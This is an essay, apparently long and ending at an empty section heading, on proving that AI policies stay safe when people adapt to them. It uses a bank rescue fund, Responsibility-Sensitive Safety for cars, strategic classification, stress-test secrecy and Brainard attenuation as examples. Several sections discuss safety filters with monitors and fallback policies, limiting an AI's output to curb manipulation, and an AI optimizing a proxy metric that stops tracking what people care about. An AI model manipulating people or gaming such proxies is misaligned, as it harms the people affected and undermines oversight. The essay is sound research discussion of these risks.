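A proof that covers every way people might respond requires a nondeterministic model, which lists possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. In such a model, a shopkeeper may raise her price by anything from 0 to 10%. A probabilistic model would also include the likelihood of these rises, such as a 30% chance of a rise of more than 5%.

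The proof applies to the real world if the model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes every behaviour the real system can produce. A model that predicts only that tomorrow's temperature will be below 50°C is sound in most cities, but too imprecise to help anyone decide what to wear. As with the second-price auction, the verifier has to show that the specification φ holds for everything in a set B, but here B contains the model's possible behaviours instead of beliefs.

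If people learn the AI's policy and switch to another behaviour in B, φ should still hold. The proof doesn't rely on people behaving as they used to, so Lucas's objection doesn't apply.

However, B has to include banks switching from one amount of cash to another. Suppose the AI counts the banks' cash each month and sets the rescue fund at 17 minus the count. If the banks always hold 12 units, the fund is 5, and if they always hold 9, it is 8, so the total is 17 either way. The rule works for every fixed amount of cash, but if the banks hold 12 when the AI counts and 9 when the crisis comes, the fund is still 5 and the total is only 14. A sound model therefore has to let each bank choose a new amount at every step, in response to anything the AI has done.

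Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness in the same step-by-step way. Roughly, whatever the real system can do next, the simplified model must also allow.

### The cost of dropping the forecast

Each bank needs 16 units in a crisis. Without a forecast of the banks' behaviour, the AI knows only that each will hold between 0 and 12 units of cash. The fund must then hold 16 units, because it may have to pay for every withdrawal. The table compares this with narrower sets, and shows what would happen if the banks cut their cash by 0.6 units for each unit of the fund.

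| Cash the model allows | Smallest fund that passes | Cash the banks then hold | Total in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 12 | 4 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| 9 to 12 | 7 | 7.8 | 14.8 |
| 6 to 12 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 0 to 12 | 16 | 2.4 | 18.4 |

In the second row, the larger fund leads the banks to cut their cash to 7.8 units, which is outside the set. The set may look cautious because the banks would hold 9 units with the fund of 5 that the AI first proposed. The third set is just wide enough, but only someone who already knew the figure of 0.6 could tell.

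The last row doesn't require such a figure. Its fund is more than three times the original 5 because the proof has to hold even if the banks keep no cash of their own. The banks would still hold 2.4 units, but the government has to pay for a fund large enough for banks that hold none.

Even this proof relies on a forecast that customers will withdraw 16 units. If they have 100 units on deposit at each bank and could withdraw them all, the fund would have to be 100. The government could cap withdrawals at 16 by law, but then some people could not get their money when they needed it. Without a cap, the AI can either trust a forecast of customers' behaviour or ask for a fund that the country may not be able to afford.

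### Robots that freeze in crowds

Robot designers have met the same trade-off. Suppose a robot needs a gap of 0.6 metres to pass between two people walking towards it, 2 metres apart. If each might drift sideways by 0.3 metres a second, the gap could shrink to 0.2 metres within three seconds, so the robot can't prove that the path is safe.

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause studied this "freezing robot" problem in 2010. In a dense enough crowd, existing planners find every path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. They write in their abstract, which fish60 (2010) posted in *Lab Meeting November 15, 2010 (fish60)*, that uncertainty in the predictions contributes little to the problem. If people are walking 0.4 metres apart, even a robot that predicts their paths perfectly has no way through. A person would get through because the others would make room.

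*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* reports 488 runs testing whether a robot navigates better when it expects people to cooperate. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Expecting less help from people did not make the robot safer, perhaps because stopping or swerving in a crowd is also risky.

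But assuming that pedestrians will cooperate means forecasting how they will respond to the robot. If they learn that it always stops for them, some may no longer make room. If the proof must cover those pedestrians too, the robot may get stuck again.

### Proving that a car is not to blame

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot ensure that no other car will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car could avoid this situation only by staying in the car park. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims for the weaker guarantee that the self-driving car will never cause an accident.

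RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules. For example, a driver must not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly, and must avoid an accident if she can do so without causing another. To follow another car safely, the rear car needs a gap of at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a before it responds, and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

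The proof works by induction. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car brakes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula rules out a collision while it brakes, and the same argument then applies again from a safe position.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 and b = 5 metres per second squared. The rear car needs up to 54.4 metres to stop. If the front car can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 21 metres, and if it can brake at 8, the gap is 29.4. A rear car that assumes 6 when the true figure is 8 could leave a gap more than 8 metres too short. With no limit on B, the gap is the full 54.4 metres, as if the front car were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the limits. IEEE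 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, covers the assumptions in such safety models. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which describes a planner based on an extended RSS, cites the standard.

The guarantee can survive some kinds of adaptation. Drivers cut in closer in front of Waymo's cars than in front of human drivers, but if a reckless cut-in causes a crash, the driver who cut in is at fault under RSS, so the guarantee holds even though the passengers may be hurt. A rescue fund could have a similar guarantee, under which the government pays 4 units to every bank and any shortfall is the fault of banks that held less than 12. This guarantee would be easy to prove, but the customers of those banks would still lose their money.

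Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also give a version of the Lucas critique. Suppose a traffic simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving policy to within one in a billion. A new policy might, once in a hundred million times, do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator could fail to model that confusion and still have predicted the old policy's accident rate correctly.

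*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to verify the RSS rules for keeping a distance from the car ahead. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that hand some of their driving functions to outside computers. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, which suits a safety guarantee. Because it generates dangerous test scenarios, it uses shorter distances based on physical limits.

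*SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts the movements of other road users, reduces this conservatism by inferring their acceleration and braking limits from past trajectories. This makes sense for a forecast, but in a proof it would bring back the original problem, because a limit based on how drivers used to brake may no longer hold once they adapt to self-driving cars.

### A game against the worst allowable response

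Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, extend this reasoning from vehicles to AI systems in general, including chatbots. They treat the interaction as a game between the AI and an imaginary opponent, who picks the most harmful human behaviour the model allows. The designer supplies a bound on what people might do in each situation and a set of failures to avoid. A situation is safe if the AI has a policy that avoids those failures forever, whatever the opponent picks within the bound.

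The rescue fund shows why the game has to cover future weeks. Suppose the banks can cut their cash by at most 3 units a week, and the AI can add at most 1 unit a week to the fund. If the banks have 12 units of cash, a fund of 4 is enough today. But in four weeks the banks could have no cash and need a fund of 16, and the fund would have grown to only 8. The AI therefore needs to start with at least 12 units, which can grow to 16 in four weeks. It would need to start with 16 if the banks could spend all their cash overnight, so a limit on how fast people can respond reduces the starting fund the proof requires.

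An AI that always made the safest move would be too cautious to be useful. Bajcsy and Fisac propose a safety filter with a fallback policy that aims only to avoid failure. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep things safe afterwards. If not, the filter replaces the action with the fallback's. For example, if the fund holds 13 units and the AI is about to spend 2 on something else, the filter stops it, because that would leave 11 and the fallback needs at least 12 to keep the fund safe. They prove that the filter avoids failure as long as the monitor is right and people stay within the bound.

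The filter doesn't depend on which behaviours are likely, so it protects people who behave unusually as well as typical users. But someone has to set the bound on possible behaviours. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a language model could help by generating varied human responses, but a sample can't show that no other response is possible. The filter also avoids only the failures that the AI can recognise, and a chatbot may not detect that it has upset someone. Until their paper, engineers had built such filters only for physical systems. For AI systems that learn, they expect only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future.

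In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) finds similar limits in methods that verify an AI while it learns. Some need an accurate model of the environment from the start, and estimates of a simplified model's error often assume that the data stay the same while the AI's policy changes. One method Delgrange hopes to extend keeps every model that fits the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. This method would reject a rescue fund of 5, because records from before the fund don't rule out banks cutting 1.2 units for each unit of the fund, which would leave them worse off than no fund.

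### Can anyone bound human psychology?

One critic of Nora Ammann's defence of guaranteed-safe AI, who had attended the workshop where the framework paper took shape, thought it absurd to claim that useful sound models were feasible. A model in which anything can happen is sound, but it can't be used to prove anything worth knowing. Another critic asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann intends the approach for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology.

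Ammann's main argument is that a model can be right without being precise. She argues that guaranteeing a virus can't infect people doesn't require simulating a whole human body. Instead, one could check every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. Because this test overapproximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But human cells have a finite list of surface proteins that doesn't change when a government announces a rule, whereas nobody has a similar list of the ways to persuade a person.

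She also proposes limiting what the AI can communicate. Suppose a problem has exactly one correct answer, and the verifier checks that the AI's answer is correct and that no other answer would be. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information of its own choosing. This method leaves the AI very little room to manipulate anyone and requires no theory of psychology.

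The government could use such an AI to find the smallest fund that passes the verifier's test. The AI couldn't talk the government into a bad plan, but the banks would still respond to the fund, so the model would need a sound bound on their cash. Many useful tasks, such as negotiating or giving advice, also have more than one acceptable answer.

Ammann also expects AI tools to make formal models much easier to write, but better tools don't by themselves provide a bound on human psychology. The examples above get their bounds from other facts, such as that a bank can't hold less than zero cash, a car's brakes have a maximum force, and the law can limit withdrawals. An AI that depends on people's choices staying within narrower limits still needs to forecast those choices.

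### What such a proof can guarantee

A proof can cover every response only if the AI can make the specification true whatever people do. This is easiest for limits on the AI's own actions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that provably works only in a certain place or for a limited time, or that people can switch off remotely. An AI could also prove, without any model of other traders, that it will never sell more than $10 million of futures in a day. But in 1987 every portfolio insurer could have kept to such a limit while their combined sales pushed the market down.

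A proof can also show that an AI's reserves are sufficient, if its obligations have an upper limit. A fund of 16 units can pay out 16 units whatever the banks do with their cash. An AI that guarantees every customer a refund needs enough money to refund them all at once.

An AI can only partly prove that an action is reversible. It may be able to prove that it can cancel a new electricity tariff within a day, but households that bought batteries because of the tariff will still have them. If a government closes a rescue fund for banks, banks that held less cash because of the fund can't call in all their loans overnight to rebuild it. To prove that everything will return to how it was, the AI would need to know how people will respond to the reversal.

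Levels of employment, welfare or trust are much harder to guarantee. Suppose the specification requires unemployment to stay below 6%. If the model allows for firms to stop hiring, the AI may have no policy that meets the requirement. If the model assumes firms won't stop hiring, the proof relies on a forecast of what they will do. With a large enough budget, the AI could guarantee a public job offer to everyone who wants one, but it couldn't guarantee that people will accept.

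Trust and welfare are also hard to define, so a specification may have to use something easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute can stop tracking what people care about once an AI optimises for it. For example, an AI could prove that every complaint will get a reply within a day, but the replies might make people trust it less.

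## Can the AI's policy be kept secret, and should it be?

A rescue fund of 16 units per bank is safe however the banks respond, but it is expensive. If no bank knew about the fund, the original fund of 5 units would get every bank through the first crisis, because banks can't adapt to a policy they don't know about. But that rescue would reveal the fund before the second crisis.

The secret may also fail before the first rescue, because banks respond to what they suspect as well as to what they know. Suppose they cut their cash by 0.6 units for each unit they expect to receive. If they expect g units from a secret fund of 5, each can pay out

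12 − 0.6g + 5

which is less than the 16 units that customers withdraw once g is above about 1.7. If the banks merely think there is one chance in three that a fund of 5 exists, the whole safety margin is gone. If rumours exaggerate and they expect 8 units, they will hold 7.2 and be 3.8 short, which is worse than if the government had published the true figure. A proof for a secret fund therefore needs a limit on what the banks believe, as well as on how strongly they respond.

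### How people work out a hidden rule

Some rules are easy to discover by testing them. Suppose a lender's AI automatically approves anyone whose income is above a secret cutoff between 20,000 and 60,000. Someone who can submit trial applications starts with 40,000, then tries 30,000 or 50,000 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After ten answers, the remaining range is only about 39 wide. Real rules use more than one number and take longer to work out, but an AI that makes thousands of decisions a day also gives outsiders thousands of answers to learn from, far more than a fund that acts once a decade.

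People can also pool what they know. SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, keeps its formula secret, so campaigners asked the public to donate their scores and tried to reconstruct the formula from them. Search engines don't publish their full ranking rules either, but many consultants make a living advising websites on how to rank higher.

Before central banks began to publish their plans, the Federal Reserve defended its secrecy in court against a request under the Freedom of Information Act. It argued, among other things, that releasing information about its procedures would make interest rates more variable. In *Monetary Mystique* (1986), Goodfriend compared the Fed's arguments with economic theory and discussed both the costs and the possible benefits of secrecy. Svensson, who also defended transparency against Morris and Shin, writes in *Monetary Mystique and the Fed's Path Toward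 Increased Transparency* that Goodfriend "completely demolished" the Fed's case.

Secrecy didn't stop traders from responding to the Fed. Reynolds's *Fed Watching and the Monetary Regime* describes a market for guessing what the Fed's policy committee would do. Wrong guesses move interest rates too, so it's far from obvious that hiding the procedures kept rates steadier.

### When hiding a rule causes mistakes

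Guesses about a secret policy can be nearly right and still do a lot of damage. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose true credit score is at least 50. Applicants can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming more likely to repay, for example by holding several credit cards, so the lender sets the cutoff at 60. If the cutoff is public, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes.

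Suppose the lender hides the cutoff and applicants believe it is 59. Those with true scores between 50 and 59 raise their scores to 59. Those between 59 and 60 think they have already passed and do nothing. The lender rejects both groups, although they all deserved loans. If applicants had guessed 61 instead, the lender would have wrongly rejected only those between 50 and 51, because they would have thought they couldn't reach the cutoff.

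Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied this problem in general. They define the price of opacity as

error rate when the rule is hidden − error rate when the rule is public

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a decision rule raises the error rate if the share of people whose results change is more than twice the public rule's error rate. For example, suppose the public rule is wrong about 3% of applicants and hiding it changes the results of 10%. At most 3% of applicants can have an earlier mistake corrected, so at least 7% are newly misjudged, and the error rate rises by at least 4 percentage points. Ghalme and colleagues also constructed a case in which hiding the rule lowered the error rate.

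They then tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. Simulated applicants changed details such as the size of the loan, either knowing the rule or inferring it from a sample of other people's results. When they knew the rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary rule applied to people who changed nothing. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few results, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. With little information, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants were denied loans they would have got under a public rule, and people with few connections to learn from did worst.

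Ghalme and colleagues simulated the applicants' behaviour and judged creditworthiness by Prosper's credit grades instead of by who repaid. The lender in their experiment also designed its rule for applicants who would know it, then hid it from them. A lender that knew what applicants would guess could design for those guesses, but secrecy makes them hard to know. A verified social model has the same problem. It has to predict how people will respond to the AI's policy even when the policy is public, and keeping the policy secret means it has to predict the rumours as well.

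More recent papers consider designers who can reveal part of a rule instead of hiding or publishing all of it. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), applicants all have the same rough idea of which rule the lender might be using, and the lender can tell them part of the truth. The right amount of information can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), the designer jointly chooses the rule and what to reveal about it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) finds that withholding the current rule can also backfire when people respond to a weighted average of earlier rules instead.

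### Secret tests for real banks

Bank regulators have had to choose how much of their stress-test models to reveal to the banks being tested. A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the regulator uses the estimate to set how much capital the bank needs. If banks know the regulator's model, they can buy assets whose risks it underestimates.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that secrecy can also do harm, because it can make banks avoid investments that would benefit society. Suppose a bank could make a profit of 1 by lending to small businesses, but would lose 20 if the loans caused it to fail the test. If the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that the secret model rates the loans as too risky, its expected loss is 2, more than the profit, so it doesn't lend. The regulator could solve this by making the test easier.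 Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best, for example if banks are very willing to take risks or if capital shortfalls don't do much harm.

The Federal Reserve has gradually revealed more about its stress tests. According to *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of that research, it gave only a broad description of its models until 2018. Then it began to publish more about certain equations and to show how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios. On 30 September 2026, its board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on the scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

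The new rules also make one kind of gaming harder. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* explains that the Fed will test banks with large trading portfolios against two market shocks and use whichever produces the larger loss. A bank that arranges its portfolio to survive one shock may do badly in the other. But Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, thinks they will significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility. He was objecting to the whole package, which also averages each bank's results over two years, and not just to the added transparency.

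### When the banks have AI too

Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2017), in *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk*, expect AI to help risk managers and the authorities that check individual banks. They also list "optimisation against the system" among the ways it could destabilise finance. A supervisor that applies the same rules consistently is fairer and cheaper than one that doesn't, but it's also easier to plan around.

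Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) warn that private firms can use AI to optimise against existing regulations. The supervisor has the harder task because it must close every serious loophole, while a bank needs to find only one. If there are 1,000 possible loopholes and the supervisor has an independent 99.9% chance of closing each, there is still a 63% chance that at least one stays open. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) expects the authorities to fall further behind private firms in their use of AI.

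Secrecy has a practical advantage even if the policy's existence and purpose are known. A bank with a copy of the supervisor's AI could privately test millions of schemes on it. Without a copy, even a bank that knows the rules in outline would have to look for gaps by trying schemes on the real supervisor, which might notice.

### Is it wrong to act on a secret policy?

Secrecy could work and still be wrong. In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is "incompatible with publicity". One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour. If the state announced its maxim, other small states would unite against it and the plan would fail.

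The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives a counterexample to Kant's publicity test. If the police announce the date of a raid on the mafia, the mafiosi will hide, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The police can pass the test by stating their principle more generally, as "we raid criminals without warning". Kant didn't say how general the principle should be, so almost any policy can pass if its defender describes it vaguely enough. Passing the test also proves little, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce a cruel policy without putting it at risk.

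Making the principle more general helps the rescue fund less than it helps the police. The police benefit because criminals who know that a raid could come at any time have to be careful every day. But banks that know the government might have a secret fund start to rely on it, which the government wants to avoid.

Even so, it isn't clear why a policy that fails when people know about it should be unjust. The philosopher David Luban suggests that the failure counts against the policy only if people's reasons for frustrating it are at least partly morally justifiable. The banks would hold less cash so that they could earn more, and that is hardly a moral objection to the fund. Taxpayers might have a better objection, since the government has promised their money without telling them.

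John Rawls's idea of public reason supports the taxpayers' complaint. Rawls held that people who exercise political power should justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. One argument for this is that citizens have a strong interest in understanding and endorsing the constraints they live under. They can't do either if a government hides both its policy and its reasons. Critics doubt that this interest is strong enough to rule out otherwise good policies. A government could also satisfy much of this interest by publishing its reasons while keeping some numbers secret.

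Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that secrecy could make an action right. His example was lying. A few lies might do more good than harm, but if everyone accepted that such lies were permissible, people would lose their aversion to lying and the harm would be much greater. So it might be right to tell those lies but wrong to recommend them openly. Sidgwick added that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret.

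Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it lets a small elite run other people's lives by principles hidden from them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They argue that if only consequences matter, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. Brad Hooker notes in *Publicity in morality* that they accept there are strong reasons for openness in most circumstances.

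Their argument would cover a secret fund of 5 only if the government could be confident that the secret would last and that the fund was a good idea. Luban questions the second condition, because even if the wise are few and leaders are few, it doesn't follow that leaders are wise. An AI might know more about banking than the public does, but people need a way to find that out before they let it act in secret, and a proof based on a model they can't see doesn't give them one.

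### Keeping only part of the policy secret

A government can publish a rule and randomise its enforcement. Suppose inspectors enforce the cash minimum by visiting each bank on 12 randomly chosen days a year. A bank that is short of cash on 30 days a year has about a 64% chance of failing at least one inspection. If the inspectors came on the first of each month, the bank could borrow cash the night before and never fail. The government has to keep each date secret only until the visit, which is much easier than hiding a policy for years.

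Randomizing the rescue itself is less useful. If the fund saved each bank with probability one half, banks might rely on it less, but the specification requires every bank to survive.

The government could also publish the goal and hide the threshold. This satisfies people who want to know what the government is doing with its power, but they will still guess the threshold, and the lending example shows how much harm a slightly wrong guess can do. Hiding the threshold makes most sense where a wrong guess makes people more careful and extra care has little downside, and less sense where caution stops people from doing something useful, as when the bank decides not to lend.

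The government could also delay disclosure, as it does with many classified documents. Outsiders could then eventually judge the policy, but it might have failed by then.

### Who checks a secret model?

Showing the policy only to auditors looks like a good compromise, because they can examine it without telling the banks. European law already works partly this way. Once the relevant duties take effect, the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit, to document how the systems work and show regulators the documentation on request. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions. A rejected loan applicant could use this right, but a bank that wanted to know the size of a rescue fund could not, because the right protects only individuals. Neither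 law generally requires a developer to publish the whole policy.

Auditors can check whether a proof is valid. In principle, everyone else could check this too, using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden program meets a condition without revealing the program. But the weak point of a verified social model is usually its assumptions about people rather than its mathematics, and a small group of auditors may not know enough about banking to see what is wrong with those assumptions.

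Secrecy has been a problem for bank stress tests. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec points out that outsiders can't independently verify how well regulators' models perform because the models are confidential. Using data from the 2008 financial crisis, he shows how inaccurate and secret models could cause costly misallocations of banks' resources.

Bankers, their rivals and their customers are often the people best placed to correct a model of the banks. They have their own interests and may mislead the government, but publishing the model lets them object and lets others judge their objections. Almost any banker who read the first proof for the rescue fund could have pointed out its mistake.

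## How strongly should an AI act on a social model it doubts?

Any banker could have predicted that banks would hold less cash once a rescue fund existed, but few could have said how much less. Suppose the AI publishes its model, hears the objections and concludes that each bank will cut its cash by between 0.4 and 0.8 units for every unit of the fund. It still has to choose the fund's size. The best-known advice from economics, called attenuation, is to act less strongly when the effect of an action is uncertain. That advice suits some problems, but here it would probably leave the banks short of cash.

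### The case for doing less

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied how a policymaker should act when she is unsure what her action will do. Suppose she wants to bring inflation, or some other outcome, to a target. If she takes an action of size u, the outcome is

a + bu

She knows a, the outcome without any action. She doesn't know b, the effect of each unit of action, but she knows that it has mean m and variance v. Let g be the gap between the target and a. Her average squared miss is

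(g − mu)² + vu²

The first part is the square of her average miss. The second comes from her uncertainty about b, and it grows as she does more. The total is smallest where its slope is zero:

−2m(g − mu) + 2vu = 0

The best action is therefore

u = gm / (m² + v)

Suppose the gap is 10, and b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so v is 0.25. The best action is 10/1.25 = 8. An action of 10 would hit the target on average, but its average squared miss would be 25. An action of 8 would fall 2 short on average, but its average squared miss would be 4 + 16 = 20. If the standard deviation were 1, the best action would be 5. The Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, who compared this to starting with a smaller dose when a medicine's strength is uncertain.

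Uncertainty about a doesn't normally change the best action, because doing less wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. But if the action tends to work best when the gap is larger than expected, the policymaker may need to do more. In the example, a covariance of −5 between a and b would raise the best action from 8 to 12.

### When doubt calls for stronger action

Brainard's policymaker knows how likely each value of b is. Robust control, which the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics from engineering, is for policymakers who don't know these probabilities. They start with a reference model and consider every model within a stated distance of it. Then they choose the action whose worst result across those models is least bad.

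Relative entropy, a common measure of distance between models, is larger when less data would be needed to show that the reference model was wrong. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation s and means d apart, it is d²/(2s²).

Barlevy's *Policymaking under uncertainty* applies worst-case reasoning to Brainard's problem. The policymaker now knows only the lowest and highest possible values of b. If both are positive, she should divide the gap by their midpoint. With a gap of 10 and b between 0.1 and 1.9, she should act at full strength, 10. But if the lowest value drops slightly, to −0.1, she should do nothing, even if that value is unlikely, because any action might make things worse.

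Barlevy also adapts an example from Sargent in which doubt leads to stronger action. Suppose a central bank knows exactly what its interest rate does, but not how long shocks to inflation last. A fraction ρ of this quarter's shock, x, will remain next quarter, and a new random shock will add to it. The bank has to act before it sees the new shock, so it offsets a fixed fraction c of x. Apart from the new shock, it misses its target by

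(ρ − c)x

If ρ is between 0.5 and 0.9, the obvious choice for c is 0.7. The bank then misses by 0.2x at either extreme. But x itself is typically larger when shocks last longer, because they pile up. If the new shocks have variance s², the variance of x is s²/(1 − ρ²), so the avoidable part of the average squared miss is

s²(ρ − c)² / (1 − ρ²)

With c = 0.7, this is 0.05s² if ρ is 0.5 and 0.21s² if ρ is 0.9. The bank can reduce the worst case to 0.09s² by raising c to 0.77.

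A bank that thought 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely, and wanted the best average result, should raise c even further, to 0.82. The stronger response therefore comes from what the bank is unsure about rather than from pessimism, since underreacting to a lasting shock does more harm than overreacting to a brief one.

Results from larger models are mixed. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, found that robust policies were more aggressive in most but not all cases. Leitemo and Söderström (2004), in *Robust Monetary Policy in the New-Keynesian Framework*, found a stronger response to cost shocks in all cases but one, and no change in the response to demand shocks. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that guarding against errors of an unknown kind called for stronger action, while guarding against the worst errors in the model's dynamics called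 for weaker action. So designers who tell an AI to be cautious also have to decide which errors it should guard against.

### What doubt would have changed in 2006

Kitagawa and Martinalli compared two rules in the simulations described earlier. The plug-in rule treats the best estimates as exact. The Bayes rule, which averages the loss over all the values that are plausible given the data, nearly always did better.

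They then applied both rules to the start of 2006, when the Federal Reserve's interest rate was about 4% and inflation was above 2%. The task was to choose a path for the rate over eight quarters that would bring inflation to 2% and output to its normal level. In one version, the Fed surprises people every quarter while they go on expecting its old behaviour. In the other, it announces the path at the start, so it surprises them only once.

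When the Fed acts by surprise, the plug-in rule raises the rate to 15.2% in the second quarter, lowers it, then raises it to 16.2% in the seventh. It swings because it relies on every estimated effect, even those the data barely support. The Bayes rule gives a smoother and more moderate path, though still well above the rates the Fed actually set.

When the Fed announces its path, the plug-in rule cuts the rate below 3% from the fourth quarter on. The Bayes rule still raises the rate moderately at first and then lowers it. The expected losses were as follows (lower is better).

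| Path | By surprise | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes rule | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| Plug-in rule | 66.2 | 179.5 |
| The Fed's actual path | 67.9 | 150.2 |

The Bayes rule had to come first in both columns because it minimises this loss, so the size of its lead is more informative than its rank. Average inflation looks worse under the announced Bayes path, where it stays above 3%, than under the plug-in path, where it approaches 2%. But the plug-in path depends on effects that nobody has measured well, so its results could be far from that average.

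Kitagawa and Martinalli warn that the surprises behind these paths are large and come quarter after quarter. People are unlikely to keep treating them as surprises, and the Lucas critique then applies. Penalizing rate changes brings both rules closer to the Fed's actual path and makes the surprises smaller.

A simpler correction, named after the statisticians James and Stein, pulls the plug-in path towards current policy. Suppose the path sets seven quarterly rates, all equally important and equally well estimated. If D² is the sum of their squared distances from the current rate, measured in standard errors, the correction multiplies each distance by

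1 − 5/D²

When D² is 20, the bank makes three-quarters of the planned change. In the simulations with surprises, the plug-in rule's typical excess loss over the best possible policy was 1.3 times that of the corrected rule, but almost 8 times that of the Bayes rule. Staying closer to current policy in general therefore gave only a small part of the benefit. The rest probably came from accounting for which effects were uncertain.

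Kitagawa and Martinalli also tried worst-case rules for a bank that can't tell from the data which of several models is right. Minimising the worst loss made little difference, because the worst model was nearly always one in which results varied widely whatever the bank did. Minimising the worst regret helped much more. Regret is the loss beyond what the best policy for a given model would have caused. The robust rule's average worst-case regret was 26.5, compared with 49.5 for the plug-in version.

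In the simulations, the same linear model generates both the estimates and the results. The Bayes rule does better there because it protects against estimation error. An AI could follow the rule perfectly and still fail if people respond to its policy differently than they did to earlier ones.

### A rescue fund with an uncertain response

If banks cut their cash by 0.4 units for each unit of the fund, a fund of 6.7 and the banks' remaining cash together cover withdrawals of 16. If they cut it by 0.8, they run out of cash when the fund reaches 15, so the fund has to cover all 16.

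To apply Brainard's rule, the AI starts with the gap of 4 between the banks' 12 units of cash and the withdrawals. Each unit of the fund closes between 0.2 and 0.6 of that gap. If every value in this range is equally likely, the mean is 0.4 and the variance is about 0.013. The best action is

4 × 0.4 / (0.4² + 0.013) ≈ 9.2

The table shows how much each bank would have left over, or how far short it would be, with this fund and two others.

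| How the AI chooses the fund | Size | Banks cut 0.4 | Banks cut 0.6 | Banks cut 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainard's rule | 9.2 | 1.5 over | 0.3 short | 2.2 short |
| Treat 0.6 as exact | 10 | 2 over | Exactly enough | 2 short |
| Cover the whole range | 16 | 5.6 over | 2.4 over | Exactly enough |

Brainard's rule makes the fund smaller because of the uncertainty, which leaves about a 58% chance that the banks run short. Barlevy's worst-case rule gives a fund of 10, which is no safer than ignoring the uncertainty. Both rules treat a surplus of 2 units as being as bad as a shortfall of 2. That may be reasonable for inflation, which can be too high or too low, but the safety specification forbids only shortfalls.

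Even a weaker guarantee requires a larger fund than the middle estimate suggests. The fund would have to be 14.3 if the specification allowed a 20% chance of a shortfall, and 16 if it allowed only 5%. Since 16 is also the size needed to cover every way the banks could respond, the AI's estimate of their response saves the government no money at the 5% limit.

Better evidence would help only if it lowered the top of the range. For example, a fund of 13.3 would be enough if the AI could rule out cuts above 0.7, but ruling out cuts below 0.5 would make no difference.

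An AI that doubts its model should act less strongly when the action itself is the danger. Suppose an AI must sell futures without lowering the market by more than 3%, and each $1 billion of sales lowers it by between 0.1% and 0.3%. The middle estimate of 0.2% would allow sales of $15 billion, but a safe limit is $10 billion, which keeps the drop within 3% even if the highest estimate is right.

### Doubt that grows with the action

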